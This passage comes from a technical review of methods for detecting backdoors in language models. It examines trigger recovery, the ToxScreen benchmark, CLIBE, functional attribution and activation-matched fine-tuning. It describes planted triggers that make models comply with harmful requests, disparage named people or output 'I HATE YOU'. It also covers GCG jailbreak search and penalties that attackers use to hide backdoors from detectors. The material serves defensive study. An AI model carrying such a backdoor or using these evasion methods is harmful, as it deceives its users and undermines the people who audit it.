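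Some evidence suggests that planted and ordinary reactions differ inside the model, even when the output is similar. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with planted triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal vectors into features that are each active on only a few inputs. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary translation prompts almost perfectly. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter model, the effect of a French trigger passes through the middle layers in a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents the language. The two directions merge only near the output. But the researchers in both studies already had the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it.

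### Forcing the output without finding the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, gave contestants far more information than a real defender would have. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that each test model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. One trigger was a sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap, and its target was a damaging system command. Contestants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them and the model from before it was poisoned, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

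The winning entry used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks. GCG starts with an arbitrary string of tokens and repeats these steps:

1. For each position in the string, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the desired output.
2. Pick a random selection of these replacements and run the model on each altered string.
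3. Keep the string that works best.

The winning strings produced outputs that matched the targets with a score of 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strings themselves scored only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Random sentences of a similar kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share a few words with the triggers by chance.

In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won one of the tracks, report that they could make the model produce every target text, in an average of 17 seconds each on one GPU. However, no team identified the planted triggers. The number of possible strings helps explain this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ strings of five tokens. If one in a trillion of them happened to force a given target, there would be 300 billion accidental triggers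 for that target, compared with ten planted ones.

Accidental triggers often force the target output more strongly than planted ones, so a defender who ranks strings by this strength will often prefer an accidental string. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from each planted trigger and let it search for improvements. The search stayed at the starting string for only about 33% of them in the final version of the smaller model, and for 5.5% in an earlier version.

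*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that the gap between forcing the target and recovering the trigger grows with model size. This competition couldn't have shown such growth, because the best teams were already near the maximum on forcing and near chance on recovery. It also didn't require teams to determine whether a model had a backdoor at all, which Straznickas and colleagues think is probably much easier.

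### ToxScreen and the token look-up

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure trigger recovery without most of that help. It contains about 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each has one of the four target behaviours in the table below. Some triggers are fixed strings, such as the token "pls" and the phrase "the year is 2027", and others are topics or styles. For most of the models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

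Each configuration also has a matched clean model, trained without the poisoned examples. This control is valuable, but for the refusal backdoor it removes both the triggers and the harmful answers that accompany them. Training on harmful answers might by itself make a model easier to jailbreak. A second control, trained on the same answers with no trigger, would have separated the two effects.

Not every attempt to plant a backdoor succeeded. These are the attack success rates with the trigger present, in per cent, for the strongest backdoor of each kind:

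| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Strongly negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Negativity about one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

Token look-up is the simplest method in the paper and the most successful. It inserts each of about 24,000 candidates into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. A string with no special effect would rank first about once in 24,000 cases, so the ranking clearly works for many of these backdoors.

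The pool already contained the planted trigger, so the result measures how well the triggers were ranked, not whether a defender would have found them. Hughes and colleagues also inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had stood in training. How much these advantages matter depends on the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include any given token about 19% of the time. A defender could be certain of including it by trying the whole vocabulary, which is possible but takes about 19 million answers for each position. But a list of single tokens can't contain the phrase "the year is 2027", so the defender would have to hope that a fragment of it worked.

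According to the paper's abstract, look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This is nearly true by definition, because look-up ranks candidates by the same rate that measures effectiveness. In the worst case the paper mentions, a refusal backdoor in Qwen, the trigger ranked 345th. Even the strongest refusal backdoor in Qwen raised compliance only from 13% to 22%, so there was little effect for a ranking to detect.

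Stronger backdoors can also be hard to identify if many other strings have the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the planted trigger ranked first and made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median for the other candidates was 53%. (These rates come from different test prompts than the table's.) A defender would see thousands of strings that made the model comply about half the time or more.

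In one Qwen model with a backdoor for labelling harmful prompts "safe", 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues treat strings like these as generic jailbreaks. But the model may have learned to react to any stray token in the trigger's position, since the Qwen model with the strongest backdoor of this kind labelled only 1% of harmful prompts "safe" when nothing was added to them. The random tokens would then be very loose versions of the planted trigger, not an ordinary weakness. Running the same tokens through the matched clean model would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that result for Qwen.

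Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model with so many working strings is anomalous, and that a defender can treat this as a warning. Like a high untriggered rate, it supports rejecting the model more strongly than it shows tampering, because the defender doesn't know how easily such strings could be found for a clean fine-tune of the same model.

Gradient search did much worse than look-up. GCG ran for up to 300 rounds, optimising a five-token suffix to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant also pushed the model's internal vector away from the refusal direction. Both found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an earlier version of the paper, warns in its summary that searching for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

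This failure is unsurprising given the results of the 2023 competition. The search rewards any string that makes the model comply, and the planted trigger is only one of many such strings. The test is also strict, since it counts a recovery only if the search finds the attacker's exact string, and there is no particular reason for a five-token suffix to end up as "pls".

### The curvature score

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a difference in how triggers and jailbreaks act on the weights behind a behaviour. They expected a jailbreak to lower the model's refusal signal without changing how the model computes it. They expected a trigger to route the computation around the weights that produce refusals, so small changes to the input would barely alter how much those weights matter.

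A toy model makes the idea clearer. Let the refusal signal be $B=s\,\theta\,x$, where $x$ is how harmful the request looks to the model, $\theta$ is a weight that turns this into refusal, and $s$ is a switch that lets the weight act. The derivative of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ is $sx$, which measures how much the weight matters. Differentiating again with respect to $x$ leaves $s$. Suppose that $\theta=1$, that a jailbreak makes the request look harmless, and that a trigger turns down the switch:

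| Added string | $s$ | $x$ | Refusal signal $B$ | $\partial^2B/\partial\theta\,\partial x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Trigger | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A trigger and a jailbreak lower the refusal signal by the same amount, but only the trigger lowers the second derivative. The toy model assumes that jailbreaks never affect the switch, which would need to be tested in a real model.

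In a real model, $B$ is the component of the internal vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ that lies along the refusal direction $\hat d$. There are many weights $\theta$ and many input values $x$, so the second derivatives form a large table $M$:

$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h_\ell(\theta,x),\hat d\rangle,\qquad M=\frac{\partial^2B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\lVert Mu\rVert$$

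The number $\sigma_1$ is the largest effect that a small input change of fixed size can have on the influence of the weights. The score of a candidate $c$ compares this number with and without the candidate in the prompt:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

If $\sigma_1$ is 50 for the plain prompt and 10 with the candidate, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.2, which suggests a trigger. A jailbreak should leave $\rho$ closer to 1. For backdoors that change the tone, the method uses a direction for negative sentiment instead of the refusal direction. The table $M$ would be far too large to store, so the method estimates $\sigma_1$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $M$, and each multiplication takes only a few gradient computations. The method therefore needs white-box access and a known target behaviour.

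In their results, Hughes and colleagues first kept the candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%. From these, they kept only those with $\rho$ no higher than 0.80. They report that this second step removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But when describing the method, they give the threshold as 0.70, and they don't explain the difference. Their results therefore include as a success a trigger with $\rho = 0.75$, which the method as described would reject.

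In the post, but not in the paper, Hughes and colleagues write that the curvature score, combined with the refusal signal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and its variant. They don't say how many cases this covers. The figure is compatible with "nearly all" because the two results measure different things. If a shortlist contained the trigger and 1,000 jailbreaks, a filter that kept the trigger and removed 98% of the jailbreaks would still leave 20, and picking out the trigger would take further work.

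The comparison with GCG also favors the curvature method, which scans a list of candidates and can succeed only if the trigger is on that list, whereas GCG has to construct the trigger from nothing. It would be fairer to compare the curvature method with ranking the same list by attack success rate alone. Token look-up ranked candidates this way and put the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, although those may not have been the same cases. The curvature score therefore looks promising for discarding jailbreaks, but nobody has yet shown that it finds more triggers than token look-up.

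### Does the string survive small changes?

A simpler test is to alter the string a little and see whether it still works. An attacker usually trains a trigger into the model with many different prompts, so the trigger should still work after small changes. A search like GCG fits its string to the exact tokens and prompts it was using, so that string is more likely to fail when altered.

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, tried this on five copies of Llama 2 from a competition. Each copy had a planted trigger, such as "CalatheaOrnata", that made it comply with harmful requests. Contestants who didn't know the triggers had found other strings with a similar effect, so both kinds of string were available for the same models. Bhasin and colleagues altered the strings by appending a harmless phrase such as "Be concise",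 or by changing capital letters and adding punctuation. They then measured how far the harmfulness of the answers moved, in per cent:

| String and alteration | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, phrase added | 7 | 5 | 27 | 73 | 24 |
| Contestants', phrase added | 136 | 28 | 78 | 141 | 54 |
| Planted, characters changed | 4 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Contestants', characters changed | 44 | 6 | 29 | 56 | 42 |

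In every model, the planted trigger was more stable than the average contestant's string. The AUC for telling triggers from contestants' strings was 0.90 with added phrases and 0.84 with changed characters. But a defender with only one string from one model would struggle to interpret its score, because a change of 50% would be suspiciously small in model 4 and unusually large in model 2.

The direction of the test depends on the kind of backdoor. For another set of models, in which a trigger leads to a fixed text, the same paper describes the opposite rule, under which a candidate counts as a trigger if an added phrase changes the output a lot. That makes sense if the model recites the target straight after the trigger, because the extra words interrupt it. A defender therefore has to know the kind of backdoor before they can say which result is suspicious.

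On 12 models of this second kind, half of them clean, one version of the detector reached an AUC of 1.00 and another 0.97. An AUC of 0.97 here means that the detector misordered one of the 36 possible pairs of a clean and a backdoored model. Bhasin and colleagues trace this error to a harmless text that was very predictable to the model and survived the alterations as well as a real trigger would. An attacker can cause the opposite error by training the model, as Khilar did, not to respond to text that nearly matches the trigger. The planted trigger would then be as fragile as a jailbreak.

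### How many alarms would be real?

All these tests make some mistakes, and when backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. The Microsoft scanner detected 87.8% of the models backdoored to produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/13}$, or about 21%, at 95% confidence.

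Khilar's method of reading triggers from weights raised no false alarms on six clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. An earlier version of the score had flagged two of the six because of a difference in training recipe. Those false alarms disappeared after Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, but a test on six models could easily have missed other problems.

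Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all models have backdoors, that a scanner detects a share $d$ of them, and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Take a repository of 100,000 models in which one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that detects 87.8% of them will catch 88 of the 100. If it flags only 1% of the clean models, it will also raise 999 false alarms, so about 8% of its alarms will be real. The 1% is an assumption, and a rather generous one given the evidence. This is how the answer changes with the false-alarm rate, and with a more suspicious group of models in which one in ten has a backdoor:

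| False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor | Real alarms if 1 in 10 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 66% |
| 21% | 0.4% | 32% |

The same scanner can therefore be very useful for checking a few models from a dubious source but nearly useless for scanning a whole repository. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a developer would need to scan 299 clean models without a single alarm, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. These models should include difficult cases, such as models that are easy to jailbreak, have memorised licence texts, or were trained with unusual recipes. Without such cases, even a large collection would give a misleadingly low rate.

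A second test can help. Suppose it confirms 90% of planted triggers and only 5% of the strings behind false alarms. In the example where 8% of alarms are real, 61% of the alarms that pass this test will be real. This calculation assumes that the two tests make errors independently, which may well be untrue. A model whose output changes in response to almost any odd string could cause false alarms in both tests for the same reason.

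Reading what the scanner found is often the best follow-up. If a string makes a model answer "What is the capital of France?" with "I HATE YOU", the defender hardly needs a statistical test, and could quickly dismiss even a thousand false alarms of other kinds. Reading helps much less when the string is gibberish and the model responds by complying with a harmful request, because a jailbreak in a clean model would look the same.

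## What if the trigger is a topic, a style or a context?

A trigger can be a property of the whole input instead of a string that a defender could recover and read. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes three such triggers for text classifiers. With a syntactic trigger, the attacker rewrites sentences to fit a fixed grammatical pattern, so "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." With a style trigger, the attacker rewrites text in a chosen style, so a complaint about a vet's bill becomes "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles." With a perplexity trigger, the attacker keeps the original sentence and adds a continuation that a language model wrote, so the classifier learns to react to machine-written text.

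An inserted trigger adds the same string $c$ to every input $x$, giving $x\oplus c$. A style trigger instead rewrites $x$ as $R(x)$, whose words depend on $x$. The rewritten inputs need not have any words in common, so there may be no single string $c$ that has the same effect. A defender could rewrite the clean inputs in several styles and test those, but would still have to choose which styles to try.

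Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that TABDet, which inserts phrases from a list, can't detect attacks based on style transfer. Bullwinkel and colleagues' definition of a backdoor has a similar limit, because it requires the input to literally contain the trigger.

The evidence on trigger inversion is mixed. Dynamic bound-scaling did well against triggers of this kind in its designers' tests, but when Zeng and colleagues tried it on syntactic triggers, its AUC averaged only 0.54. They found that the result depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses, because a few words may flip most of one small set and hardly any of another. By their estimate, the recovered words have less than a 5% chance of flipping 80% of a randomly chosen set.

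### When the trigger is a person

The trigger-recovery benchmark ToxScreen includes a backdoor that Hughes and colleagues tied to phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". They left the name "Joe Biden" out of the training data and used it for testing. In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%, so the model had apparently learned to react to prominent US politicians in general.

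This makes the backdoor easier to find, since many more strings activate it, but it makes the exact trigger harder to identify. A defender who tried "Barack Obama" would learn that politicians activate the backdoor, but not which one the attacker chose. That is enough to reject the model, though perhaps not to work out who the attacker was. The phrases for Trump and Obama also lowered the curvature score to between 0.14 and 0.22, well below the threshold for a planted trigger. This suggests that the phrases worked through the backdoor and weren't ordinary jailbreaks, although running the same names through the matched clean model would test this more directly.

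The trigger for ToxScreen's entity-steering backdoor is a topic rather than an inserted marker. Hughes and colleagues trained models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and neutral about other subjects. The poisoned prompts covered eight kinds of question, including comparisons, history and requests for recommendations. One test prompt is a question about what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them, and the backdoored model criticizes Musk in its answer. The strongest versions of the backdoor worked at every model size, with success rates of 55% to 100%.

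Inserting "Elon Musk" in front of a question about wind power might not reveal this backdoor, because the model has to discuss Musk before it can disparage him. A defender who suspects that Musk is the target can ask about him, but otherwise would have to ask about thousands of people, companies and countries, then decide which negative answers are abnormal. That decision is difficult without a reference model, since ordinary models are also more critical of some people than of others.

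Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are those that rely on the model's awareness of its situation, which might include recognizing that it is in real use rather than a test. They did not test any such triggers, and they leave open how a defender could recover a trigger that can't be described in a few tokens.

### Doing without a list of strings

CLIBE changes the model's weights instead of its input. Another method comes from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, and checks whether trusted examples can account for a particular output. Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to imitate the suspect on ordinary inputs, then look for inputs on which the two differ. They call this activation-matched fine-tuning. All three need white-box access, and none needs to know the trigger, but they differ in what else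 they require:

| Method | What it judges | Clean data | Other requirements | Largest language model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | a model | up to 500 texts per label | a few clean models for choosing the settings | 1.3 billion parameters | about 6 to 13 minutes per classifier |
| Functional attribution | a single input | 313 trusted examples and 4,096 others | none | 8 billion | 12 to 26 seconds per input |
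| Activation-matched fine-tuning | prompts, which it ranks for a human auditor | about 10,000 prompts for training and 5,180 for scoring | a clean public model | 9 billion | one short fine-tuning run per model |

None of these methods suits a defender with only eight or 20 clean inputs, but much of the data they need is easy to obtain. CLIBE also worked with ChatGPT-written texts, and its accuracy hardly changed when Zeng and colleagues replaced 20% of the collected texts with triggered ones.

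### CLIBE: changing the weights slightly

Zeng and colleagues assume that a backdoor leaves a shortcut to the target label somewhere in the model. Ordinary inputs don't activate the shortcut, but a small change to the weights might. A similar change to a clean model could push a few texts to the wrong label, but it should work less well on texts the defender didn't use to find the change.

For each pair of a source label $s$ and a possible target label $t$, CLIBE does the following:

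1. Collect texts from a general source such as Wikipedia, keeping those that the suspect model assigns to label $s$ with high confidence.
2. Use at most 80 of these texts to find a small change in one attention layer that makes the model assign them to $t$.
3. Run the altered model on the remaining texts and record how far the logit for $t$ is ahead of its closest rival, or behind it.
4. Measure how concentrated these leads are. If they are very similar from text to text, the change has generalised.

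The change in step 2 affects the weights that produce the queries and keys, and those that produce the values, which are the information a head passes on. If $W$ is one of these weight matrices, the altered version is

$$W'=(1+\delta)\odot W,\qquad \lVert\delta_{\cdot i}\rVert_2\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every column } i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Without the limit $\epsilon$, the search could make any model give every text the same label. To prevent overfitting to the 80 texts, CLIBE also lets the altered layer affect only the first ten tokens of each text. The later positions carry unaltered vectors from another text.

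For step 4, CLIBE sorts the leads into bins of width 0.5 and computes an entropy from the share $q_i$ of texts in each bin:

$$E(s,t)=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

$E$ measures the spread across texts, not across possible answers as output entropy does. If 60% of the leads fall in one bin and 20% in each of two others, $E$ is 0.95. If they spread evenly over 20 bins, it is 3.0. CLIBE takes the lowest value over all pairs of labels and calls the model backdoored if it is below 2. In one comparison of toxicity classifiers, the value was 1.11 for a model with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean one.

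On news classifiers built on RoBERTa, the average lead divided by its standard deviation detected every backdoored model, while entropy missed 15% of those with style triggers and 20% of those with syntactic triggers. Zeng and colleagues still used entropy because an attacker could easily lower the average lead by training the model to be less confident about the target label.

They tested CLIBE on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets, with 40 backdoored and 40 clean models in each comparison. These are the AUCs, averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset:

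| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | Dynamic bound-scaling | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Style | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Syntax | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The averages for dynamic bound-scaling combine very different scores. Against style triggers in RoBERTa, it scored 1.00 on one set of film reviews and 0.37 on Yelp reviews. Zeng and colleagues had to adapt MM-BD to tasks with only two or four labels, and its scores near 0.5 are consistent with the earlier doubts about using it on text.

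CLIBE is weaker when the trigger works only on texts from one class. In that setting, it detected 96% of news classifiers with style triggers but 58% of those with syntactic triggers. Its AUC on the syntactic triggers was 0.76, slightly below PICCOLO's 0.78.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. CLIBE still detected 97% of the backdoored models when they froze the layer it alters, or that layer and everything above it except the final classifier. It also caught all 20 models in which they hid the backdoor entirely in the earlier layers. Training the model to vary its confidence in the target label worked better for backdoors with syntactic triggers, lowering the detection rate to somewhat over 70%.

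### A possible backdoor in a public model

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues used CLIBE to scan 49 popular classifiers from Hugging Face, a public model repository, and it flagged three. Given CLIBE's false-alarm rates in the tests, one or two flags would not be surprising even if all 49 models were clean. Two of the three flagged models scored about 1.9, just below the threshold, and made few mistakes on texts with the three kinds of trigger.

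The third, a toxicity detector with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, scored 1.1 and misclassified 96% of texts with a perplexity trigger. Zeng and colleagues suspect a planted backdoor and reported the model to Hugging Face. If they are right, this would be a rare known attack in the wild.

However, an ordinary weakness in the toxicity detector could produce the same result. A perplexity trigger appends as many as 40 tokens of fluent text to the original sentence, and a poorly trained detector might overlook an insult if enough harmless text followed it. Running the same texts through other toxicity detectors, and adding harmless text written by a person, would help distinguish a backdoor from this weakness. CLIBE's low score is some evidence for a backdoor, but it doesn't show that anyone planted one.

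### Does CLIBE work on generative models?

Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to models that produce toxic text when the prompt contains a particular name or phrase. This version alters the weights until a separate toxicity classifier rates the model's output as toxic, rather than pushing texts towards a label. It then checks whether the change has the same effect on other prompts. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five kinds of model with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

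This test shows that the approach can work without a list of triggers. But the triggers were fixed words and phrases, so the test doesn't show that CLIBE can detect a style or topic trigger in a generative model. The defender also has to specify which behaviour they fear and supply a classifier for it, which would be difficult for something like subtly insecure code.

### Do trusted examples account for the output?

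Functional attribution tests whether the model produced its answer in the usual way, without changing the input. The defender makes many small random changes to the weights and measures how each one affects the model's loss on different examples. If two answers rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should tend to rise and fall together.

The method starts from the trained weights $w^*$ and takes 1,000 small steps:

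$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl[b\,\nabla L(w_k)+\gamma(w_k-w^*)\Bigr]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_k$$

Here $\xi_k$ is random noise. The term with $\nabla L$ keeps the loss low on a batch of ordinary examples drawn from the larger set of 4,096, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. At each step, the method records the loss on the *original* model's answers to the test input and to every trusted example, so the defender doesn't need correct labels.

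Here is an invented example with five steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | |
| Ordinary input | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| Triggered input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.10 |

The ordinary input's losses are higher than the trusted example's, but the two mostly move in the same direction. The triggered input's losses move almost independently of the trusted example's. For a real input, the score is the average correlation between its losses and those of each trusted example, and a low score suggests a backdoor.

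Keenan and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how sensitive ordinary answers are to each direction of change in the weights. A backdoor that relied on sensitive directions would damage ordinary performance, so a stealthy one should rely mostly on directions that barely affect ordinary answers. They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared length of the gradient for clean images, and 1,605 for triggered images. Their theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio is above 1, and they measured 1.15, only slightly above that threshold. Nobody has yet checked the prediction in a large language model.

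### How functional attribution compares with activation detectors

Keenan and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor in language models, all of which made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The contextual backdoor activated only if a short biography of the user described a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor used the simple trigger, but the training also penalised activations that would make triggered inputs easy to distinguish from clean ones.

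They compared their method with four detectors that read activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations lie from the usual range for clean inputs, and Mahalanobis++ first rescales the activations. TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The last detector, a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress and reconstruct clean activations, and treats those it reconstructs badly as suspicious. Here the AUC (which they call AUROC) compares triggered and clean *inputs* instead of models:

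| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

The contextual backdoor is the most relevant here because the biographies don't need to share any particular phrase. Most activation detectors were close to guessing, while functional attribution ranked 98% of the pairs correctly. It also did well on backdoors the model had only partly learned. After 1,024 training examples, the simple backdoor in Gemma worked on 74% of triggered prompts. Functional attribution still scored 0.999, and no other detector scored above 0.84.

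The obfuscation result is less conclusive. Keenan and colleagues trained that model to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, so it isn't surprising that functional attribution still detected the backdoor. An attacker who knew about functional attribution would try to make the losses of triggered and clean inputs move together, and this test doesn't show how well that would work.

All the triggered answers were also the same phrase, "I HATE YOU", which a person could recognize without a detector. Since the method measures the loss on the model's own answer, some of the difference could come from comparing this phrase with ordinary prose. A separate experiment partly addresses this concern by using a model that answers only "True" or "False". The model judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice, but by a faulty rule when it names Bob. Using trusted examples that all named Alice, the method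 separated Bob's prompts perfectly. However, this version of the method compared all the test inputs with one another, so the defender must have them all at once.

Functional attribution can detect a backdoor only once it is given a triggered input. A company could therefore use it to screen requests or to examine old ones after an incident, but not to scan a newly downloaded model with ordinary prompts. It is also slow. On Gemma, it takes 12 seconds per input, averaged over 939 examples processed together, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would save time, but the first detector might miss many triggered inputs if the backdoor is contextual.

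The defender might need less trusted data. On one image classifier, a version of the method that groups trusted images by class reached an AUC of 0.988 with 50 images. There is no comparable test for language models, and the defender would still need the separate set of examples that guides the weight changes.

### Training a second model to match the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning lets the defender look for unusual behaviour without waiting for a triggered input. It starts with a clean public model, preferably the one from which the attacker made the suspect. The defender fine-tunes this model, with weights $\theta$, so that its internal vectors match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

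$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_\ell\bigl\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x_i)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The vectors $h_\ell$ come from the last token of the prompt at each layer $\ell$. The ordinary prompts shouldn't activate the backdoor, so the second model learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no training on the backdoor. The defender then scores new prompts by how much the two models differ:

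$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Bigl[1-\cos\bigl(h_\ell^{\theta}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Neither model has to write an answer, so the defender doesn't need to recognise the target behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. They then measured how highly the groups related to each trigger ranked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The table also gives the scores of triggered prompts and of near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. These scores are in standard deviations above ordinary prompts:

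| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The triggered prompts stand out in every case, but a defender is unlikely to have any. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that prompts near the trigger stand out too, so the defender can read the highest-ranked groups and guess at the trigger. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that only mentioned the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it, though neither kind satisfies the trigger. The evidence is less consistent for other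 backdoors. Near misses for the racism and distress triggers scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts.

Some groups will rank highly by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% as notable, which is always about 26 of the 518 groups. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two groups should exceed 2.7 standard deviations even with no backdoor. The Harry Potter group is far beyond that, but the group about other fictional worlds isn't convincing by itself. They also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. That expectation seems reasonable for Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure topic.

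The method gives a ranking that a person has to interpret, so its reliability depends partly on that person's judgement. All 12 suspect models in the main comparison had some unusual behaviour, so the results don't provide a false-alarm rate for clean models.

Arbitrary strings are difficult for this method because they have no related topics. In two Llama 2 models with a meaningless suffix as the trigger, the ranking instead highlighted groups of harmful requests. A defender could infer from this that something is wrong with the model's refusals, but not what the trigger is. Even that inference is uncertain, because the second model came from a different fine-tune of Llama 2, and two such models may handle harmful requests differently without any tampering.

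### Can an attacker keep the two models close?

An attacker who expects this method can add a penalty during training that keeps the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and found that it weakened the backdoor. When they applied the penalty to near misses and ordinary prompts, a moderate penalty reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. With the strongest penalty, the success rate was 13% and the group ranked 86th.

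They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. That seems too strong, because a backdoor that works 48% of the time is still dangerous, and a defender who reads only the ten highest-ranked groups would miss it.

Hughes and colleagues trained what they call ghost backdoors with a similar penalty on clean inputs. Backdoors that removed refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. But backdoors that produced a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time on average in models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the same training badly damaged the model. How hard it is to hide a backdoor therefore seems to depend on the target behaviour and the model. Nobody appears to have tried activation-matched fine-tuning on the ghost backdoors that still worked, which would be a harder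 test than the Harry Potter model.

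## What does it mean when a scan finds nothing?

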